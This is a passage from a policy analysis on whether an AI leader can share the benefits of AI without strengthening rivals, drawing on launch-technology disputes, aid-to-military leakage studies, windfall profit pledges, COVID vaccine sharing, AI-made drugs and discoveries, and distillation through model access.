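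The second order was meant to keep Intelsat the only global system and had little to do with weapons. It applied to launches, which are a product, as well as to technology. If NASA puts a foreign satellite on an American rocket in Florida, the customer's engineers learn very little about the rocket.

The United States applied this policy to Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites that France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build together. The two countries planned to launch the satellites on Europa II, a European rocket, but its only flight failed in November 1971 and its backers cancelled it in 1973. The United States was then the only realistic supplier of launches. It was willing to launch Symphonie as an experiment but not as a commercial service that could compete with Intelsat. France and West Germany accepted the condition, and American rockets launched the satellites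 in December 1974 and August 1975.

By then Europe had decided to build another rocket. In July 1973, ministers approved what became Ariane, with France paying more than 60% of the cost. It first flew on Christmas Eve 1979. In October 1983 an Ariane launched a satellite for Intelsat itself, and by the late 1980s Ariane had about half the world market for commercial launches.

American obstruction over Symphonie probably helped Ariane by weakening European opposition to it. Britain and West Germany had doubted that Europe should spend so much on something it could buy from the Americans, and the dispute showed that the Americans might attach conditions to the sale. The timing supports the popular view that the obstruction created Ariane up to a point, but French leaders would have wanted a launcher anyway. France had launched its first satellite on its own rocket in 1965, and European governments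 had been working together on a launcher since the early 1960s. Even after the dispute, France got its rocket only in a package that also included a laboratory for the American space shuttle, which West Germany wanted, and a maritime satellite for Britain.

The Symphonie case counts against any simple link between leakage and broken promises. Launching the satellite would have leaked almost nothing, but the United States still hesitated for commercial reasons. Its refusal helped produce a European rocket that a more relaxed policy might have delayed.

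### Being refused, and being helped

In 1969 the United States agreed to let American companies share the technology of the Thor-Delta rocket with Japan, on the condition that Japan use it peacefully and not pass it on to other countries. Japan's first rocket under the agreement flew in 1975. The conditions made it hard to sell launches abroad, so Japan developed the H-II, a large rocket built with its own technology, which first flew in 1994. Europe, which had faced American conditions and refusals, had its own launcher fifteen years earlier.

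Two cases are limited evidence, especially as France wanted independence from Washington more than Japan did. But by helping Japan, the United States gained a long-lasting say over what a capable country did with its rockets. Refusing to help India had the opposite effect. India finished the second Rajasthan reactor without Canada, then built more to a similar design, and its suppliers had no say over those.

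Sharing satellites did eventually leak technical knowledge, through people. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite crashed seconds after lift-off. Engineers from Loral, the American company that built the satellite, took part in a review of the failure, and in 2002 Loral agreed to pay $20 million to settle allegations that it had broken export rules. The danger came from engineers explaining a failure to other engineers, which fits Kroenig's emphasis on tacit knowledge. Congress meanwhile placed commercial satellites under the same export controls as weapons. A European manufacturer responded by selling satellites without the controlled American parts, including to China.

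Few countries could respond to a refusal in that way. France, West Germany, India and Japan already had strong engineers and enough money to fund their work for a decade, while most of Intelsat's members never tried to build a rocket. A leader that shares only the product can therefore expect most recipients to accept it without developing the process themselves, but those that do develop it are likely to be the ones the leader was most worried about.

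## Money: how much aid and profit-sharing turns into military strength

A country learns nothing about rockets, reactors or AI from receiving money, so in that respect money is safer to share than the reactor Canada gave India. But a government can spend money on anything that others will sell it, often even when the giver has specified what the money is for.

### How a grant for clinics can pay for arms

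Suppose a government plans to spend $100 million on clinics and $80 million on its army. A donor then offers $50 million for clinics. The government builds the clinics it had planned and uses the donor's money to pay for half of them. The donor can inspect every building and receipt and find nothing wrong. But the government has $50 million of its own left over, and if it spends all of it on the army, the military budget rises to $130 million. If the donor had paid for clinics that the government was never going to build, the aid would not have freed any money for the army.

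The leakage of such a grant is therefore

$$\lambda = d \times a$$

where $d$ is the fraction of the grant that replaces the government's own spending, and $a$ is the fraction of the freed money that goes to the armed forces.

Research on health aid gives some evidence about $d$. *Military Spending and Official Development Assistance in Recipient States* (Tian and Lopes da Silva, 2020) cites a University of Washington finding that governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14 for every dollar of health aid they received. *The Uses and Abuses of Foreign Aid* (Kono and Montinola, 2013) reports a cut of 57 cents in Uganda. Nobody knows where Uganda's savings went, although its military spending was rising at the time. The average low-income government spends 7.9% of its budget on the military. If Uganda had spent the same share of its savings on the military, the leakage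 would have been 0.57 × 0.079, or about 4.5 cents per dollar of aid. If it had spent all of them on the military, the leakage would have been 57 cents.

### What aid does to military budgets

Most studies skip these two steps and test directly whether countries that get more aid spend more on their armed forces. They use official development aid, which by definition can't pay for armies. The OECD, which sets the rules, would not count a British project to train and equip Lebanese troops on the Syrian border. Development aid can therefore raise military spending only by freeing other money.

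The leakage of aid into military budgets is hard to measure because donors don't give aid at random. They may cut it when a country starts arming, which would hide leakage, or increase it when an ally is at war, which would exaggerate leakage. Economists therefore look for an "instrument", something that changes how much aid a country gets but has no other effect on its military budget, and use only the variation in aid that the instrument explains.

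Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, who did some of the best-known work on whether aid raises military spending, changed their answer. In *War and military expenditure in developing countries and their consequences for development*, Collier (2006) reported that aid had no significant effect on military spending, and took this as a sign that donors could stop governments from diverting it. A year later, in *Unintended Consequences*, Collier and Hoeffler (2007) concluded from global data for 1960 to 1999 that aid was an important cause of military spending. They used each recipient's political, cultural and geographic closeness to the five largest donors as an instrument for aid.

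They estimated that extra aid worth 1% of GDP raised military spending by 3.3% of its existing level. A country that spends 3.5% of GDP on its military, which Collier gives as the world average, would therefore spend about 0.12% of GDP more, or about 12 cents per dollar of extra aid.

Tian and Lopes da Silva report that Collier and Hoeffler also claimed that aid almost doubles military spending in Africa, which would mean that aid indirectly pays for nearly half of it. This would happen if 12 cents of each dollar of aid leaked into military spending in a country that receives about four times as much aid as it spends on its armed forces.

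Langlotz and Potrafke (2019), in *Does Development Aid Increase Military Expenditure?*, doubt that closeness to donors is a good instrument, because a country close to a powerful donor may keep its army small if it expects the donor to protect it. If that is the main flaw, the true leakage is higher than 12 cents, since expected protection would have lowered the estimate.

Langlotz and Potrafke base their own instrument on the number and size of the parties in donor governments. Coalitions of many parties tend to spend more because each partner wants its own projects, and some of the extra spending goes to aid. Countries that receive aid every year get more of this increase than countries that receive it occasionally. Langlotz and Potrafke compare the two groups' military budgets as donor coalitions change, assuming that the make-up of a Dutch coalition, for example, affects an African country's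 military budget only through aid.

In a study of 124 aid recipients from 1975 to 2012, an estimated 5 to 24 cents of each dollar of aid leaked into military spending, a range that includes Collier and Hoeffler's figure. But the result depended on Liberia, which had two civil wars in the period. In 1994 Liberia spent about 30% of its GDP on the military and received aid worth 27% of GDP. Without Liberia the estimates are still positive, but they could easily be due to chance.

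Leaving Liberia out is reasonable when judging the typical recipient. War had wrecked its economy, which pushes up both ratios because they are shares of GDP. But a leader that fears leakage is likely to worry more about extreme recipients than typical ones.

| Study | Countries and years | How it handles non-random aid | Military spending per extra dollar of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and Hoeffler | 161, 1960–1999 | Closeness to the five largest donors | About 12 cents at average military spending |
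| Kono and Montinola | 109, 1960–2004 | Similarity of foreign policy, plus a statistical technique | Higher in autocracies, no clear effect in democracies |
| Langlotz and Potrafke | 124, 1975–2012 | Parties in donor coalitions | 5 to 24 cents; no clear effect without Liberia |
| Tian and Lopes da Silva | 93, 2008–2017 | Compares military budgets with aid from earlier years | Correlation in poor states, largely explained by war |

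### Which recipients divert the most

Kono and Montinola argue that how much aid reaches the military depends on the type of government. An autocrat stays in power by rewarding a small group of supporters and repressing everyone else, and the army is useful for both. A democratic leader who gave health money to the generals would risk losing the next election. Langlotz and Potrafke could not confirm this. An earlier version of their study seemed to show more aid reaching the military in autocracies, but the result for democracies depended partly on Israel.

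The findings are more consistent for countries at war. Langlotz and Potrafke find some leakage of aid into military spending in countries in conflict, and in countries where aid is very large relative to the government's own spending. Tian and Lopes da Silva also conclude that armed conflict largely explains why aid and military spending rise together in low-income states. War increases a country's need for both soldiers and relief, so some of the apparent leakage may be aid and military spending rising separately. Correlations alone can't distinguish this from actual leakage.

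Who gives the money may also matter. Langlotz and Potrafke estimate that between 26 and 98 cents of each dollar leaks into military spending when the aid comes from a group of donors that includes France, Germany and Japan, even with Liberia excluded. They estimate no leakage for a group that includes the United States, Britain and the Scandinavian countries. They suspect the second group's aid leaks less because more of it goes through charities and international bodies. But the difference was no longer significant when they sorted donors by how much aid bypassed governments, so their explanation remains a plausible guess. Older research they cite found that American aid to eight major recipients between 1972 and 1987 was closely linked to higher military spending.

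These data include almost no cases like an AI leader paying a rival. Donors seldom fund states they regard as enemies, and most recipients were poor countries with no prospect of threatening the donor. *Buying Trouble* (2017), a study of aid and rivalry, warns that aid given for a foreign-policy purpose can encourage militarised behaviour that defeats the purpose. The findings on war suggest a similar risk. Governments choose how much of the freed money goes to the army, and a government that feels threatened will probably choose a larger share. A state whose rival has just won the AI race might feel very threatened.

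### Pledging a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known plan for sharing AI profits, a commitment that AI companies would make in advance. O'Keefe explains in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, that a company would donate part of its profits to causes that benefit everyone once those profits exceeded 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so the threshold is about $1.2 trillion, well above any profit a company has yet made. If a company earned $2 trillion and gave away a tenth of the amount above the threshold, it would donate $80 billion.

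Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* notes that the proposal doesn't settle where the money should go, beyond suggesting that donations should do the most good per dollar. That rule would probably favour very poor people, few of whom live in states that could challenge an AI leader. The essay mainly objects that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated, which is also when it would be hardest to make a company keep its promise.

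*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack) models when firms would want to pledge part of the prize for building transformative AI. In the model, firms race to build it, and each can go faster by taking less care. A pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms take more care. Suppose two firms regard losing to each other as 80% as bad as disaster, and the leading firm's head start is small enough that it accepts a 75% risk of disaster to win. If both pledge half of the prize, and the leading firm values a donated dollar at 80 cents, the risk falls to 55%. The leading firm's expected reward, counting the chance of disaster, rises from 25% to about 40% of the full prize.

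Now suppose the leading firm values a donated dollar at only 20 cents, perhaps because it thinks some of the money will strengthen its competitors. The risk of disaster falls only to 70%, and the firm's expected reward drops to 18% of the prize, so it would rather not join. So even in a model that leaves out military force, a firm's willingness to share can depend on who receives the money.

Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. They also acknowledge that a company with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its commitment. The company's home government might also stop the payments if it thought they were arming an enemy.

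### Funds, shares and payments to individuals

Dennis and colleagues list three methods of sharing the proceeds of AI: a global development fund, equity in AI companies, and cash transfers. These methods differ in how easily a recipient government can get hold of the money.

Because a fund chooses its projects, it can try to keep $d$ low by paying only for things that a government would not have bought itself. This is hard because the most useful projects are often the ones a sensible government would have paid for anyway. For countries emerging from civil war, Collier, Chauvet and Hegre (2009), in *The Security Challenge in Conflict-Prone Countries*, suggest that donors instead watch the military budget and make a cap on it a condition of aid, since they can't trace the effects of their money through a whole budget.

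The cap is clever because it would work whatever the money was nominally for, but governments can hide military spending. After Britain pressed Uganda to limit its military budget, some military spending turned up under education. Collier and colleagues propose independent checks on the accounts, and answer complaints about sovereignty by pointing out that a government can always refuse the aid. A great power probably would refuse it, and a cap would also miss much of what an AI leader fears, since a government can fund an AI laboratory from its science budget.

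Shares in AI companies would give a country a stake in future growth. Shares it can sell are little different from cash, while shares that only provide dividends deliver the money more slowly. Non-voting shares would give it no say in the company. The leader could also freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. Being able to do so would limit the danger to the leader but make the promise less valuable to the recipient, which would lose access to its shares if the two countries seriously quarreled.

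Payments to individuals look safest. If a government collects 15% of people's income in tax and spends 7.9% of its budget on the military, only about 1.2 cents of each dollar reaches the armed forces directly, a tenth of Collier and Hoeffler's 12-cent figure for aid. The earlier limits for a leader with a clear lead were 0.3 over one year and 0.03 over ten. Payments to individuals would meet both limits, while aid at 12 cents per dollar would meet only the first.

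A determined government could still take much more. It could cut its own payments to the poor, which would free up more money in a country with a large welfare system. It could also force people to exchange their dollars at the central bank for half their value, and keep the difference. Even at a fair rate, the central bank would end up with dollars, which a state short of foreign currency needs to import weapons.

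Whether a state could turn those dollars into AI depends on what others will sell. If the leader and its allies control the supply of advanced chips and enforce an export ban, the state couldn't buy many, though it could pay smugglers or rent computing time abroad. Skilled people are harder to control than chips, and a state with $1 billion could offer a hundred researchers $10 million each. But China's government can already afford that, so the extra money would help a middle power with an underfunded AI programme more than a rival that mainly lacks chips.

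### A small share of a very large income

If AI makes the leader's economy grow enormously, a tiny share of its income could greatly raise living standards elsewhere. Even today, 1% of American output, which is about $31 trillion a year, would be $310 billion. One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Split equally among those roughly 820 million people, $310 billion would give each about $380 a year, or just over $1 a day. Because the $3 line is adjusted for price differences, and a dollar buys considerably more in a poor country than in the United States, this would probably lift most of them above it. If American output grew tenfold, 0.1% of it would provide the same amount.

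The money that leaks from aid into military spending can be large relative to the recipients' military budgets. About two-thirds of the world's poorest people live in sub-Saharan Africa, so roughly $200 billion of the aid would go there. The National Interest's *The Lure of Military Corruption* (2016) put the military spending of all 54 African states at about $50 billion a year. If 12 cents of each aid dollar leaked into military spending, the $24 billion would raise that total by nearly half. If 1.2 cents leaked, the rise would be about 5%.

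Neither increase would endanger the United States, which spends about $1 trillion a year on its own forces, but both would put Africans at risk. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, estimate that when one country arms, it and its neighbour respond to each other until the original increase has more than doubled in both. This matters to a leader that wants its money to help people, even if not to one that worries only about challenges to itself. A leader with either concern would do better to pay individuals than treasuries.

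If the $310 billion went to China in exchange for a deal on AI, it would equal about 1.5% of China's GDP. China's military spending is somewhat over $300 billion a year by most outside estimates. If Collier and Hoeffler's estimate applied, the payment would raise that spending by about 5%, or $15 billion. If China spent the whole payment on arms, its military budget would roughly double. None of the aid studies covered a payment to a great power, so we can't tell from them which figure is closer to the truth. American officials would presumably plan for an increase of more than $15 billion.

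If the American economy grew tenfold and the United States gave away 1% of its output, the gift would be worth $3.1 trillion a year, ten times what China now spends on its military. But the United States could then spend about $10 trillion a year on its own forces without devoting a larger share of its economy to them, so in a contest of ships and aircraft it could pay for a defence against whatever the gift bought.

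This reassurance is weaker for weapons that need little money. If AI also makes drones ten times cheaper, each dollar diverted to the military buys ten times as many. A laboratory working on a pathogen might need only a few million dollars. But a government that wanted such a laboratory could probably fund it without aid, so for the cheapest weapons, the leader's money adds little to the existing danger.

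## Medicines, machines and discoveries: which AI-made goods carry capability with them

A government can buy missiles with cash, but it would have to sell a crate of medicine first. A leader that gives goods instead of money therefore makes it harder for the recipient to buy weapons. The goods may still strengthen the recipient, depending on what it can do with them besides consume them. Three tests help to sort goods by this risk.

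The copying test is whether the recipient can work back from the good to the means of making it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who first developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family hid the instrument under drapes while using it, presumably because any surgeon who got a good look could have had a pair made. A microchip is the opposite case, since examining one under a microscope doesn't give the recipient the factory needed to make it.

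A good passes the weapons test if the recipient's armed forces could not use it as it stands. It passes the productivity test if it would not make the recipient better at producing many other things, including arms and AI. Failing the copying test may not matter much, though. For example, a recipient that copies forceps gains only the ability to make them, which threatens nobody.

### Vaccine doses, and how to make them

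In 2021 governments and companies argued about sharing COVID-19 vaccines and the methods for making them. The most advanced were mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Rich countries donated doses, but the companies behind the mRNA vaccines did not share their methods.

The vaccine doses come close to passing all three tests. They expire within months, an army can do little with them except vaccinate its soldiers, and it is hard to work out from a vial how to manufacture more. A vaccine would be different if its owner planned to spread the disease it prevents. Donors were still slow to ship the doses, so fear of arming a rival cannot have been the only obstacle to sharing.

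*COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity* (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022) compares pledges with deliveries for COVAX, the international scheme that bought and distributed COVID-19 vaccines. Countries had pledged to donate 1.3 billion doses by June 2022, and COVAX had delivered 543 million donated doses by the end of 2021. The United States had delivered 43% of its pledge, France 37%, Canada 31% and Britain 22%. Only Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered everything they promised. More than half of the donations to COVAX arrived in the last six weeks of the year, and the head of the World Health Organization complained that two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months of shelf life left. By the end of 2021, 8.5% of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than three-quarters in richer countries.

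Domestic demand explains most of the delay. Large deliveries began only in the second half of 2021, once donors had given two doses to most of their own adults who wanted them. Earlier that year, the United States made its manufacturers serve American orders first and sent almost nothing abroad. It even stockpiled the AstraZeneca vaccine, which its regulator had not approved. India banned exports, which cut COVAX off from the factory it expected to supply most of its AstraZeneca doses.

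Commercial terms slowed donations further. Leaked contracts barred the US government from using the doses outside the United States, and the European Union took six months or more to agree terms with each of three manufacturers for donating through COVAX. One sticking point was liability for side effects. Foreign policy also affected who received doses. Russia, India and China gave none through COVAX and favoured neighbours or allies instead, and Paraguay's foreign ministry claimed that China had offered the country vaccines in return for cutting ties with Taiwan.

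De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng count national security among the donors' motives, and by that they mean protecting people at home from disease. None of the donors they describe held back doses for fear of making the recipient stronger.

In 2022 the shortage turned into a surplus. COVAX eventually distributed nearly two billion doses, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). Health Policy Watch reported that, according to modelling by Imperial College London, COVAX vaccines had helped avert 2.7 million deaths in 92 lower-income countries by the end of 2022. Donors did share on a large scale, but mostly after sharing no longer meant fewer doses for their own citizens. By then many people no longer wanted the vaccine. An AI leader might likewise hold back a new drug while it was scarce, however harmless the drug was.

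### Refusing to share the method

Fear of rivals did arise in the United States over sharing the know-how to make vaccines. In May 2021 President Biden backed negotiations on waiving intellectual property rights so that poorer countries could make their own COVID vaccines. *U.S. wants COVID vaccine patent waiver to benefit world* (Shalal, O'Donnell and Lawder, 2021) reported that officials were looking for ways to keep mRNA technology from reaching China and Russia. Both countries already had vaccines made by other methods. The worry was that mRNA might lead to many other treatments, and that learning to make one mRNA vaccine would give a country a start on them.

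Commerce is still a better explanation for the refusals. The companies had profits to protect, and Baek's *Pfizer and Moderna* reports that they themselves raised the argument about China and Russia in a closed meeting with American officials. The campaign group Public Citizen pointed out in *Don’t Buy Pharma’s Latest Distraction* that BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, had already licensed a Chinese company to make their vaccine. The companies also turned down South Africa, which poses little military threat to the United States. In Davies's *Covid-19*, they said that sharing would not increase supply in the short term and could divert raw materials from existing factories. The health lawyer Ellen 't Hoen thought they were really protecting future cancer treatments, which Pfizer and BioNTech denied.

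A government may also be unable to deliver the know-how it has promised. Patents are public, but companies keep details such as temperatures and growing conditions as trade secrets. James Pooley, a former official of the UN's intellectual property agency, warned in Shalal and colleagues' report that if Washington couldn't supply this information, people would see another broken promise. A leader whose AI methods belong to private companies could have the same difficulty.

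WHO launched a hub in South Africa in June 2021 to teach companies in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines. Afrigen, a Cape Town company, used public information to copy Moderna's vaccine, which it chose because Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic. By February 2022, Afrigen had made its first tiny batches (Meyer 2022, *Moderna wouldn’t share its vaccine technology*).

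A producer that can make a small batch of a vaccine may still be years from selling an approved one. Martin Friede of WHO estimated that approval would take up to three years without a manufacturer's help and 12 to 18 months with it (Jerving, 2022, *Without shared tech, South Africa's mRNA COVID-19 jab faces 2-year lag*). By that estimate, the companies' know-how would save up to two years. Other firms provided some of the missing help, and Friede told Health Policy Watch that a few biotech companies had offered to share what they knew about large-scale production.

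In May 2026 Afrigen received a certificate to make products for early clinical trials. Cullinan (2026) reports in *'Failure was Never an Option'* that Afrigen's 15 partners on four continents are using what they learned from it to work on cancer, dengue and foot-and-mouth disease. The American officials were therefore right that mRNA know-how has many uses. But Afrigen and its partners may struggle to find buyers, because their products will probably cost more than those of the big companies. A recipient that accepts a formula and a factory instead of regular shipments will also need customers.

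BioNTech proposed a plan that fell between supplying doses and sharing know-how. It would ship factories to Africa in sea containers, and its own workers would run them at first. A leader worried about know-how leaking might like this, because the recipient would get local production while the giver's staff kept control of the process. The plan didn't reassure everyone in Africa, especially because a consultancy that BioNTech paid had told South African officials to stop the hub from copying Moderna's vaccine.

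### What a pill gives away

A rival can learn little about an AI by studying a drug it designed. One such drug is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally precedes approval.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found a candidate drug for fibrosis. One program searched tissue data and scientific literature for proteins that might drive the disease, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. Another designed molecules to fit a pocket in that enzyme. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones, then improved them because the early versions dissolved poorly and broke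 down too fast. It took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the candidate drug.

A patient who takes rentosertib learns only whether it helps. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, those who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

A generic manufacturer hardly needs the pill to learn how to make rentosertib, because Insilico has published the chemistry in journals and in a patent application. The manufacturer would still have to produce the drug cheaply, satisfy regulators, and get a licence or wait for the patent to expire. Even then, it would have gained the ability to make only one lung drug. Rentosertib fails the copying test, but while Insilico would lose some sales, its home country's security would be almost unaffected.

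A rival laboratory can learn more, nearly all of it from the papers. It can design its own drug against TNIK without having to search for a target, and if the Phase 3 trial succeeds, it will know that the target is worth the money. It can also learn roughly what to expect from AI. In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) said that it typically makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme and takes 12 to 18 months to do work that usually takes two and a half to four years. But the laboratory can't recover the trained models or Insilico's private data from a pill. Using the models would be more sensitive, since software that searches for helpful molecules could presumably search for poisons too.

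Rentosertib is also hard to describe as one country sharing a benefit with another. Insilico issues its announcements from Massachusetts, lists its shares in Hong Kong and has researchers in Shanghai and Abu Dhabi. The earlier trial took place entirely in China.

### Forecasts, diagnoses and robots

A weather forecast is among the safest things a leader could share. In 2026 Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30% better than the official American forecasts, according to Michael Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. A country that received such forecasts could evacuate people sooner. It could also save the forecasts and train a model to imitate them, but would gain little, because AI weather models learn mainly from records of past weather, many of which are public.

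Weather forecasts have more trouble passing the weapons test, because they have military uses. Allied commanders chose the date of the Normandy landings in 1944 partly on the advice of weather forecasters, and navies today still want to know where storms are heading. But most armed forces already have decent forecasts, so a slightly better one adds little. The leader could also send only storm warnings for densely populated areas.

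Medical diagnosis is similar if the recipient gets only the diagnoses. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reports that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. A diagnosis is of little use beyond the patient it concerns. But many thousands of diagnoses, together with the questions the system asked and the tests it ordered, might help a rival train its own medical AI.

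General-purpose robots fail the productivity test because they can do many kinds of work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A robot that can pack car parts can probably pack ammunition, so it comes close to failing the weapons test too. Engineers could take the robot apart to study its motors and joints. If the AI model runs on a computer inside the robot, they might also extract the weights, and the leader would have given away the model too.

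If robots could build more robots, a small gift of them could become a large one. A recipient that started with 10,000 robots and doubled their number every year would have about 10 million after ten years. Today's robots are far from being able to do this, and building more would take materials, chips and energy as well as labour. But a leader that expected robots to gain this ability would have to judge the gift by how large it could become.

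Factories vary much more in how much capability they carry. A plant that presses one kind of tablet adds little to a country's general abilities, but the staff of an mRNA plant learn skills they can apply to other vaccines and treatments. A plant full of general-purpose robots could switch from making tractors to making drones. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Good | Can the recipient work back to the means of making it? | Military use as it stands | Effect on general productive power |
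|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine dose | With difficulty, over years | Protects soldiers | Small |
| Rentosertib | Yes, but only for this drug | Almost none | Very small |
| Storm forecast | Hardly | Helps plan operations | Small |
| Diagnosis of one patient | Hardly | Helps treat soldiers | Small |
| mRNA factory | Yes, if local staff run it | Little | Moderate, mostly in medicine |
| General-purpose robot | Partly, perhaps including the AI model | Considerable | Large |

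A leader could make robots safer to share by running the robots' AI model on its own computers and refusing military tasks. The recipient would then depend on the leader to keep its factories running, and might reasonably worry about what the robots' cameras were sending back.

### Discoveries that nobody can take back

A discovery is know-how from the start. Once somebody publishes a proof, an algorithm or a drug target, every reader can keep it for good. The publisher also can't share it with Malawi while withholding it from China.

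AI companies gave away many discoveries in autumn 2026, mostly without having promised them to anyone. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026).

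A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an enormous achievement with almost no military use. Although the hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which matter in encryption, a code-breaker can already assume that it is true and try whatever follows from it.

An algorithm could be more useful. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it in radar, telephones and medical scanners. The standard method takes about $n \log n$ steps for a signal with $n$ points. In November OpenAI proved that about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ steps are enough, and that no method of the usual kind can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. For a signal with about a million points, the formulas give roughly 20 million steps for the standard method and 4.5 million for the new one, using logarithms to base 2. But the formulas leave out constant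 factors, which could make the new method slower for any signal people actually process. If it does prove practical, hospitals and navies everywhere, including the leader's, will be able to use it.

Some discoveries could be used as weapons as soon as they were published. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in October an internal version of Claude worked out the origin of the unexplained numbers behind widely used American encryption standards. The answer made a secret backdoor much less plausible. If Claude had instead found a way to break the standards, publishing it would have let every intelligence service in the world use it. A sensible leader would hold such a result back, at least until people had replaced the standards.

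People can't always tell in advance which discoveries are dangerous. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory. By the late 1970s it was the basis of a new kind of encryption. Published proofs may also help a rival's AI more directly, because models can train on them. The first version of Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which would give a competitor a lot of correct mathematical reasoning. But the competitor would get only the finished reasoning, not the model or the failed attempts that came before.

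The leader can't cancel a published discovery, but recipients may never know about the ones it withholds. They would notice a late shipment of medicine. The Chamberlen family kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, until the surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device in 1723. A pledge to share discoveries may therefore be the easiest for a leader to keep, but also the hardest for anyone else to check.

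### Health and wealth as slow sources of power

Even goods that pass all three tests could eventually make a country stronger. Healthy people can work more, and a richer country can afford a bigger army. One might object that no gift is harmless, because a malaria drug also adds to military strength, only more slowly than a chip does.

But a child whom a malaria drug saves this year won't join an army or an AI laboratory for about twenty years. Adults return to work sooner, but the effect on national power is still small. Suppose free medicines raised a country's growth by half a percentage point a year, which would be a remarkable success. After ten years, its economy would be about 5% larger. If it spent 2% of GDP on its armed forces, the extra military spending would be about 0.1% of GDP. An AI race like the one Aschenbrenner describes could be over long before then. Some drugs would add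 even less. Rentosertib, for example, treats pulmonary fibrosis, which is most common in people over 60, so it would mainly help people near or past retirement.

The objection is stronger for a pledge meant to last for generations. The same extra half-point of growth a year would make the economy 28% larger after fifty years. America's growing reluctance to trade with China suggests that a leader whose advantage is fading may come to resent even slow gains.

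Advanced AI might change how quickly health and wealth become power. If machines did most of the work, a healthier population would add less to a country's strength than it does now, so medicines would be even safer to share. Wealth could become more dangerous, because a government could spend its income on robots that produce more income.

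## Access to AI models as a service: what users can take away

A leader that shares medicines or proofs chooses which problems its AI works on. Recipients may prefer to ask their own questions, such as why a wheat crop is failing or how to shorten a hospital's waiting list. The leader can let them do this and still keep the model by running it as an online service. A user in Nairobi types a question, and the model runs in one of the leader's data centres and sends back only the answer. Researchers call this structured access. The owner controls who uses the model and how, and nobody else gets the weights.

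Structured access looks like the natural middle course between sending products, such as pills, and sending the model itself. Toner (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a thief who copies a leading model's weights does not need the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A user of the service, by contrast, gets only answers, and the owner can read the questions, refuse some of them or close the account.

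Users can still gain capabilities through the service. A rival can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation), or use the leader's model directly for work on weapons, cyberattacks or AI research.

### Training one model on another's answers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. Language models produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and give every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens the teacher chose. In the simplest version, this means reducing

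$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $q$ is the probability the student assigns to each token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises the chance to 80%, the token adds only 0.22. After training on enough examples, the student can often handle similar questions that were not among them.

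Google researchers developed an early form of distillation in 2015 for recognising images and speech. AI companies now routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and academics distil other people's models for research. Toner considers most of this legitimate. The dispute is about companies that violate a competitor's terms of service by using its model to build a rival model.

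A strong model can help train a weaker one in other ways. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a strong model to invent practice problems, clean up training data and mark the weaker model's attempts. Good marking is harder to get for harder tasks. Almost any program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether the weaker one has rewritten a large piece of software in another programming language without breaking it.

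Distillation can't copy a whole model, as Toner stresses, though it can speed up or replace some stages of building one. A developer using it still needs a decent model to start from, as well as engineers and chips. What users can take away from a service therefore depends heavily on who they are. A health ministry could save every answer it received and be no closer to building a rival AI, while a good AI laboratory might learn a lot from the same answers.

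### What companies and governments have reported

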